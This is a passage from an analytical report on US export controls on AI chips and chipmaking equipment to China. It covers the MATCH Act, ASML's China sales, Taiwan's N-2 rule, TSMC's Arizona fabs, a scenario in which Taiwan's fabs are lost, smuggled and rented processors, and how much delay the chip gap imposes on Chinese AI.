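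ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only make Chinese companies build their own tools faster. That may happen, but a servicing ban would also affect the machines China already has, which could deteriorate within a year without maintenance. The ban would probably hurt SMIC more at first than it helped Chinese toolmakers, but by the early 2030s the help could outweigh the harm.

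ASML's dependence on China is falling. China provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025, or roughly €10 billion of €32.7 billion, and ASML expects about 20 per cent in 2026. The investment research firm Morningstar thought the MATCH Act could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of sales, but that ASML could sell most of the affected machines elsewhere because demand is strong. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the threatened sales at up to $9 billion. ASML's third-quarter sales were a record €11.7 billion, so it could probably absorb the loss while the AI boom lasts.

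### Beijing's response and the state of the bill

China's embassy in Washington condemned the three chip bills in July. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and said this would serve nobody's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The statement included no specific threat of retaliation. But China's rare-earth magnets give it an effective way to retaliate, and they helped it get the restriction on chip-design software lifted in 2025.

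The House's defence bill of 8 December contains a weaker version of the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, said it would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies may now sell to China (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had said that the bill was too broad and might be delayed until 2027 (IO+, 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*).

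On 9 December 2026, the House and the Senate had rival defence bills, and the MATCH Act was not law. Sjoerdsma was travelling to Washington that day to lobby against it. If Congress passed it by the end of the year, allies would have until late May 2027 under a 150-day deadline, or until late August under a 240-day one.

### Taiwan's own controls

American agreements with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking tools do not include Taiwan. The Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan's Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* explains that Taiwan's companies have mostly followed American rules directly, and that TSMC lost little by dropping Huawei because other customers wanted more chips than it could make. Even so, Huawei later obtained dies for its Ascend processors from TSMC.

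Taiwan has since added controls of its own. In June 2025 it put Huawei and SMIC on its list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need a government permit to export controlled high-tech goods to either. This affects more than finished chips, because Taiwan also has many suppliers of materials and factory services. Taiwan separately protects a list of "national core technologies", which includes manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres and below, and the law punishes people who pass them to China.

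The same list limits what TSMC may make abroad. In early 2025 the Global Taiwan Institute wrote that Taiwan no longer required overseas factories to stay one or two generations behind. But according to PC Gamer's *Taiwan plans to keep cutting-edge nodes close to home*, Lin Fa-cheng, a deputy head of Taiwan's science council, later told legislators that companies may transfer only technology at least two generations old, the "N-2" principle. The later statement is the better guide, although PC Gamer's example of the rule, making 1.6-nanometre chips in America once Taiwan makes 1.4-nanometre ones, seems to describe a lag of one generation.

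The rule's effect on TSMC's American plans depends on whether officials count A16 as a new generation or as a version of N2. If it is a new generation, TSMC could make N3 abroad once A16 is in production, and N2 after A14 starts in 2028. If it is a version of N2, even N3 would have to wait until 2028, and N2 until about 2031.

### What TSMC makes in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab has made chips in volume on N4, a refined version of N5, since the end of 2024. At the start of 2026, TSMC planned to begin N3 production in a second fab in the second half of 2027. A third fab is scheduled to make N2 and A16 chips by the end of the decade.

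| Process | Volume production in Taiwan | In Arizona | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | 2022 | end of 2024 | over 2 years |
| N3 | end of 2022 | second half of 2027, planned | nearly 5 years |
| N2 | end of 2025 | 2028 to 2029, planned | 3 to 4 years |

These dates fit the N-2 principle only if A16 counts as a generation. TSMC has said that about 30 per cent of its capacity for N2 and newer processes will eventually be in Arizona. The factories it plans to build with the $100 billion announced in July 2026 will add little capacity before the end of the decade.

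TSMC's Arizona fabs also depend on Taiwan for research, senior engineers and some production steps. TSMC has sent AI wafers made in Arizona back to Taiwan for advanced packaging. The Global Taiwan Institute finds it hard to imagine the American fabs running without inputs from the main sites in Taiwan.

### If Taiwan's factories stopped

A war could destroy TSMC's fabs, and a blockade could shut them down by cutting off imports. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and the fabs need a steady supply of foreign chemicals, spare parts and technical help. TSMC's chairman has warned that an invasion would leave the company unable to operate because it depends on these links. For the same reason, China could not simply capture the fabs and run them.

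Outside Taiwan, leading-edge production would come mainly from three companies' factories. The table shows roughly what they could make now. TSMC's figure is the capacity it originally planned for its first Arizona fab. Samsung does not publish its capacity, so its range is an assumption.

| Factories | Process | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 18A | 15,000 to 30,000 |
| TSMC Arizona | N4 | about 20,000 |
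| Samsung | 5-nanometre class or better | 20,000 to 60,000 (assumed) |
| Total without Taiwan | | 55,000 to 110,000 |
| China | 7-nanometre class | 20,000 to 60,000 |

The total is about the same as the capacity TSMC is building for N2 alone. The United States and its allies would therefore have between 0.9 and 5.5 times as many advanced wafers as China. Their processes would be better, since even N4 is about a fifth denser than SMIC's N+3, but the volume gap would be far smaller than today. Much of Samsung's capacity is in South Korea, which would be close to any war over Taiwan.

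The gap in process quality would shrink less at first, since SMIC is also four to six years behind Intel. The larger effect would come later, because the world would lose its fastest-moving chipmaker and most of the work that company's engineers do on new nodes. If Intel then stopped at 18A, SMIC could match the density of 18A's larger cells between 2030 and 2032, the estimated dates for SMIC's "N+5" process.

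#### AI processors without Taiwan

The supply of AI processors would depend first on packaging. TSMC already makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona. At the low defect rate rumoured for TSMC's N5 and N6, each wafer would yield about 34 flawless dies of the largest size. If the Arizona fab made nothing else, 20,000 wafers a month would supply about four million two-die processors a year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million processors in 2026 and Huawei to make 1.5 million much slower ones.

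That figure is a maximum, and without the packaging plants in Taiwan, actual output could be close to zero at first. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona, but it is not due to start production until about 2028. Intel already has advanced packaging plants outside Taiwan. It could probably help sooner by packaging chips from Arizona than by making Nvidia's designs on 18A, because moving a design to another company's process takes years. The packaging would still have to be redesigned and tested, and Intel would have to package these chips while replacing the parts it buys from TSMC for its own processors.

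A war would also cut China off from Taiwanese chips of all kinds, and American allies would probably stop servicing China's chipmaking machines and selling it parts. SMIC's output could then fall within a year or so. The United States would still have far less of the advantage its export controls depend on, though China would not necessarily take the lead.

### Does dependence on Taiwan's chips deter an attack?

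The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" around 2000. It refers to the argument that China would hesitate to attack Taiwan because China's electronics industry needs Taiwanese chips, and because the United States would defend a supplier it cannot replace. In 2021 the scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan strengthen the first deterrent by threatening to destroy its own fabs if China invaded.

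China still has a lot to lose. The Global Taiwan Institute notes that Taiwanese exports to China grew in the years after the first broad export controls, partly because Chinese companies were stockpiling. Most Taiwanese chip companies either make products below the control thresholds or have permission to keep selling.

But the Institute doubts that chips explain either Taiwan's independence or China's wish to take the island. Beijing's claim is decades older than TSMC. A government that sees unification as a matter of national survival might accept the loss of its chip supply and the much wider economic damage of a war. The lack of an attack so far is weak evidence for the shield, because American military power and the difficulty of crossing the Taiwan Strait could explain it equally well.

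Export controls may also weaken the shield. Huawei can no longer buy processors from TSMC, so it has less to lose if TSMC stops production, while Nvidia would lose nearly all its supply. The better the controls work, the more a war would hurt American AI companies relative to Chinese ones. This alone is unlikely to lead China to start a war, but it removes one reason not to.

New fabs in Arizona protect the United States against the loss of Taiwan, but they similarly give a future American president less reason to defend it. TSMC's foreign investments are already a political issue in Taiwan, where opposition politicians accused the governing party in 2022 of "gifting" the company to the United States. The N-2 principle keeps the newest processes in Taiwan, which preserves some of America's dependence and some of the risk that the Arizona fabs are meant to reduce.

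## Is the lead long enough to justify restricting exports?

CSET published an early, full case for restricting exports in December 2019, almost three years before the broad American controls. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, argued that lithography machines were the tightest bottleneck in China's supply of AI chips. Only ASML sold EUV machines, and only ASML and Nikon sold immersion DUV machines. If the United States, the Netherlands and Japan withheld both kinds, Chinese factories would eventually be unable to make chips finer than 90 nanometres, while leading AI chips were already at 16 nanometres or below. Khan thought China would probably need foreign machines for at least another decade.

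Khan also considered how far the controls should extend. The Chinese company SMEE was already developing a 90-nanometre machine, so a ban on foreign machines of that class might mainly have shifted customers to SMEE. The ban would also have added little security, because AI chips made at 90 nanometres would be far slower and less efficient than the best ones.

Seven years later, the forecast has held for EUV. The 90-nanometre limit remains untested because ASML kept selling immersion machines to China, and SMIC used them to reach 7 nanometres. Khan had warned of lost sales, Chinese retaliation, and toolmakers moving work to countries without controls. China has used its rare-earth magnets as leverage, and American toolmakers now ship more from factories abroad, but their sales have grown.

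Khan's plan would have left China dependent on imported AI chips. Later policy withheld many of those chips too. Put together, the case for controls on machines and chips has five premises:

1. Chipmakers and toolmakers in the United States and allied countries are years ahead of China's.
2. Their lead depends on things that governments can withhold.
3. China cannot replace those things before the period that matters.
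4. With fewer and weaker chips, China will have weaker AI and less military capability.
5. The benefits are worth the costs.

SMIC is about six years behind TSMC, and governments can withhold EUV machines because only ASML makes them. Governments have less power over etching and deposition machines, and the United States needs Dutch and Japanese consent. Whether this lead is long enough to justify restricting exports depends first on what the United States wants to do with it.

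### What is the lead for?

In the early 2000s, American licensing officers tried to keep China about two generations behind. A lead of two generations is enough for that. TSMC took five and a half years to advance two full nodes, from N5 to N2. The EUV ban is much stricter than the earlier practice, which today would let SMIC buy what it needs for a process like N5.

For finished chips, however, the decision to license Nvidia's H200 came close to the old practice. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, two generations before Rubin, which Nvidia has just begun to ship. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that Nvidia's best chip had 23.6 times the processing performance of the best one it could sell to China under the previous rules, and that approval of the H200 cut this to 3.54 times. The gap will widen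 again as Nvidia's products improve, unless the government raises the limit.

Three weeks before the October 2022 controls, Sullivan (2022) rejected this "sliding scale" approach in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, in favour of the largest lead possible in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, former Commerce official Kevin Wolf called the speech "a transformational document". Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *As Large of a Lead as Possible*, read the new aim as covering biotechnology and clean energy too, though Sullivan's only examples in that passage were chips.

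Sullivan's aim doesn't require the lead to be a minimum length. Even a one-year lead is worth extending if the benefits of the extra time outweigh the drawbacks of the restrictions. But the aim gives officials no obvious point at which to stop adding restrictions, since almost any new one might lengthen the lead a little.

#### Selling to keep China dependent

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to keep selling chips to China. In written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that America is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. The day before, EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported his warning that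 restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Trump administration allowed H200 sales partly because some officials worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor.

The hope is that Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips will keep needing them. Huawei would then have fewer customers, and Washington could withhold the chips in a crisis. This works only if the chip Nvidia is allowed to sell stays better than Huawei's best for as long as the dependence is meant to last. On Huawei's roadmap, no Ascend chip matches Nvidia's H200 in both speed and memory until the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027. Nvidia could therefore keep Chinese customers with the H200 until about 2028. After that, the United States would have to permit sales of better chips, and each better chip would give China more computing power.

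Huawei's shortages weaken this argument, because for now an H200 sold to China mostly adds to the country's total supply of AI chips and takes little business from Huawei.

Buyers also need a supplier they can rely on. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, called H200 shipments to China so far "trivial", according to ChinaTechNews' *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in a single quarter and stopped shipping them, Betz reported in November in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, with about as much computing power as the chips Huawei makes in a month. Colette Kress, the acting chief executive, announced the halt a week after Huang stepped down, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to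 China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang has since returned, but a Chinese company that planned around the H200 in the summer had lost its supplier by November.

### From years to computing power

A lead in chipmaking affects AI through the computing power it denies. The amount a country's chipmakers produce in a year is

wafers × working processors per wafer × performance per processor.

If China used all its 7-nanometre-class capacity, 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, for Huawei's Ascend 950, it would make the equivalent of 2.3 million to 10.8 million H100s a year. That is 10 to 47 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million in 2026. The estimate assumes 19 to 30 finished processors per wafer, each half as fast as an H100. Huawei will actually make about 880,000, mainly because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. If the higher wafer estimate is right, the memory shortage contributes more to today's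 gap than SMIC's process does.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's slower processors to matter more as Chinese memory production grows. Counting only Huawei processors with Chinese HBM, it estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which gives it nearly 200 times as much computing power overall. For 2028 it estimates 11 times the memory and 9 times the computing power per gigabyte, or about 100 times as much overall.

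#### Converting a lag into a ratio

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If a follower's output is L years behind on that trend, the leader makes 2^(12L/9) times as much.

| Lag in total output | Ratio if output doubles every 9 months | Ratio if it doubles every 12 months |
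|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 years | 6 | 4 |
| 3.5 years | 25 | 11 |
| 5 years | 100 | 32 |

The last column matters because growth may be slowing. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but it was not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

Huawei's output is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's, which puts Huawei three and a half years behind on this trend. The gap is probably closer to three years, because growth was about sixfold in 2023.

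SMIC's six-year process lag should not be used in this formula, because it would give a ratio of about 250, ten times the actual gap. The lag reduces SMIC's transistor density by roughly a factor of two. Output also depends on the number of wafers, the yield, the memory, the size and design of the processors, and how much customers spend. AI computing power has grown so quickly mainly because companies have bought more and larger processors, and only partly because transistors have shrunk.

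The two lags can therefore change independently. If CXMT tripled its HBM production, Huawei could make far more processors even if SMIC's process stayed the same. If SMIC matched N5 but had too few DUV machines to use the process widely, its process lag would shrink but China's output would hardly change.

Even a very fast expansion of China's HBM capacity would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia in 2030. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China has 18 times as much HBM capacity at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make the equivalent of 12 million to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. But Nvidia's output will presumably keep growing too. If it grows as fast from 2028 to 2030 as Epoch AI expects from 2026 to 2028, Huawei's output in 2030 will be only 3 to 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

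#### How long a single sale matters

Developers train models on all the chips they have, old and new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the year-end stock was new. At that pace, a single sale of chips can matter a great deal at first but very little a few years later.

The Council on Foreign Relations considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, more than three times what IAPS thinks the January rule allows. China would get more computing power than it could make itself in any single year before 2028 or 2029. If four large Chinese companies split the chips equally and each put its share in a single data centre, each centre would be nearly three times as powerful as the largest one operating in late 2025. The three million chips would equal 13 per cent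 of Nvidia's 2026 output, but only about 3 per cent of its expected 2028 output.

### What does less computing power do to AI?

Better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A country short of chips can therefore reach today's American level of AI later, with less computing power than the United States has now.

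A simple estimate of the delay is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level, which is ln G / ln(g × a) years. Here G is the ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's, g is the factor by which the follower's computing power grows each year, and a is the factor by which algorithms improve each year. The table assumes that China's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and that its developers have algorithms as good as the Americans'.

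| Gap in computing power | Delay if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Delay if they improve 60-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 11 months | 4 months |
| 25-fold | 19 months | 8 months |
| 200-fold | 32 months | 13 months |

A 25-fold gap, or a lag of three and a half years in output, therefore delays China's AI by 8 to 19 months. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, the gap would be 200-fold, but the delay would still be only about one to two and a half years.

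One measurement is close to the shorter delays. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best model at hacking tasks among those that anyone can download. It matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This covers only one skill, and Chinese developers have not had to rely on Chinese chips. They may also have learned from American models. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official who wants stricter controls, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* that Chinese laboratories train their models on the answers of American ones on a large scale.

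Efficient algorithms are a strong argument against export controls if the aim is to keep China from gaining a particular ability, such as finding flaws in software, for many years. They are a weaker argument if the aim is to stay ahead, because American developers can use the same methods. If a new method halves the computing power needed to run a model, both countries can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and the ratio of American to Chinese copies stays the same.

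#### Rented and smuggled processors

Chinese developers can also use American chips without importing them. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that they were remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Feith described a larger gap in the rules. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it apparently also stopped enforcing an older restriction on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A subsidiary in Malaysia could then buy servers with Blackwell processors, which its parent could not buy in China. BIS clarified on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence.

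Renting computing power abroad weakens the argument that fewer chips in China mean weaker Chinese AI. But it leaves the United States with more control than selling chips does, because a data centre operator in Malaysia can cut off a customer in a day, while a processor in Shanghai keeps working for years. Of all the ways to keep China dependent, renting is the easiest to reverse, provided that someone checks who the customers are. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that Feith supports, would extend export controls to rented computing power.

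Smuggled chips offer no such control. Huang told the senators that smuggling was taking place but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Feith cites an estimate that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total AI computing power and three-quarters of what Huawei will make in 2026. China's shortage is therefore smaller than a comparison of Huawei with Nvidia suggests.

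### Do weapons need advanced chips?

Most weapons do not need cutting-edge chips, as the F-22's outdated processor showed, and SMIC's current chips are far better than a missile or a radar usually needs. Weapons also need few chips. Ten thousand missiles with one processor each would need only tens of wafers. Sullivan said that sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He meant this as evidence that export controls work, but it also shows that an army can keep fighting with very ordinary chips.

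The military case for controls on advanced chips therefore depends on AI. Feith points to Israel's strikes on individual Iranian leaders in 2025 and Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers as signs of a new kind of precise warfare. Both attacks needed good intelligence, and Ukraine's also needed cheap drones. Feith does not say how much computing power either attack used, so the attacks are weak evidence that an army needs large numbers of advanced processors.

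Training a model also takes far more hardware than running it. According to Barnett, a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. A military unit could therefore use a handful of smuggled processors to run one copy and plan an operation. Feith cites a Reuters report that two Chinese universities with close ties to the army had bought restricted servers despite being on the Entity List.

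Export controls can still affect the military by delaying the training of China's best models, which its armed forces may later adopt. They can also limit tasks that need many copies of a model running at once, such as searching all of a country's satellite images every day or making thousands of automated hacking attempts in parallel. These may turn out to be the most important military uses of AI, in which case the gap in chip volume would matter more to an army than the age of the chips in its weapons.

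Commercial companies train China's best models, so the United States can use export controls to restrict China's military AI only by restricting the country's whole AI industry. This gives the policy much greater downsides than an embargo on weapons parts.

### What do the restrictions cost?

Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. As with the toolmakers, losing that revenue hurts little during the AI boom but would hurt more in a slump.

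Feith argues that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is the wrong measure, because American companies also sell cloud services and AI models, and Chinese companies with plenty of Nvidia chips would compete with them around the world. The Council on Foreign Relations found no large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran. It also noted that American cloud companies spend seven times as much on data centres as their Chinese competitors, and attributed the difference mainly to China's shortage of chips. That explanation is plausible, though American companies also have larger revenues and find it easier to raise money.

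The most prominent people in this debate have a stake in it. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs large numbers of the same chips.

The drawback of controls that is hardest to estimate is how much they help Chinese suppliers. Feith, like Allen, replies that China didn't need export controls to push it to dominate other industries, and adds that looser rules would subsidise its chip industry.

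Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that export controls have rarely stopped a technology from spreading. Britain banned exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, but rival industries grew up in the United States and continental Europe, and Britain abolished the ban in the mid-nineteenth century. They think today's performance gap is unlikely to last long either, and that investing in new technology is a better way to stay ahead. The British case is good evidence that a lead won't last forever, but a government may need it to last only a few years.

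### When does the lead have to hold?

Forecasts of when AI will match skilled people at most work differ by more than a decade. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, AI systems take over most AI research by 2027. One participant in *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, defends the scenario's portrayal of China as still well behind at that point. But the participant thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in computing power and AI after 2030, because by then China may have its own EUV machines and the United States may be short of electricity. This is one person's judgement, and 2030 is early for Chinese EUV machines, but it shows how much the value of the current lead depends on when AI matches skilled people.

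| | If AI matters most before 2030 | If it matters most after 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese EUV machines in volume production | very unlikely | possible (2033 to 2042) |
| Processors withheld in 2026 | a large loss to China | almost irrelevant |
| New chipmaking machines withheld in 2026 | a modest loss | potentially a large loss |
| Growth of Chinese suppliers | mostly too late to matter | matters fully |

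Strict controls seem to make more sense if policymakers care mainly about the near term, since China would feel the shortage at once and its new suppliers would arrive too late to help. Substitution is more worrying over a longer period, because the new suppliers would remain after the shortage ended.

This reasoning works well for processors and memory, but less well for new machines, because a ban on them works slowly. Anyone who expects very capable AI by 2028 should care more about processors, HBM, rented computing power and the servicing of machines China already has. Someone who expects it in 2040 should care most about machines, even though a ban on them also gives Chinese toolmakers customers.

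The EUV ban still looks worthwhile over a long period, even if it led China to build its own machine five years sooner, with volume production in 2037 instead of 2042. Without the ban, SMIC could have been using ASML's machines since about 2019 and would have had 18 years of practice by 2037. The case for restricting etching and deposition tools is much weaker, because Chinese toolmakers are already gaining ground there.

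A better long-run argument for holding back is that a threat to cut off supplies is fully effective only once, because the other side then starts to replace them. If the critical period is in the 2030s, continued Chinese dependence on ASML might give the United States more influence then. However, China was planning its own EUV machine before the ban, so it might have escaped that dependence anyway.

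#### What a delay is worth

A delay of 8 to 19 months is valuable if someone uses it. Companies could fix software flaws before Chinese models can find them, armed forces could prepare defences, and governments could agree on limits. Barnett argues that governments should preserve their ability to restrain AI even if they do not want to use it now, because better algorithms and widely scattered chips will make AI harder to restrain later.

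Barnett's argument supports strict controls on smuggling, since governments cannot monitor chips they do not know about. It also gives a reason to worry that export controls may lead China to replace foreign chips with its own. Governments can track new AI chips today because very few factories make them, with machines and memory from a handful of suppliers. A complete second supply chain in China would be much harder for other countries to monitor. Controls that gain a year or so in the 2020s could therefore make an agreement with China harder to verify in the 2030s.
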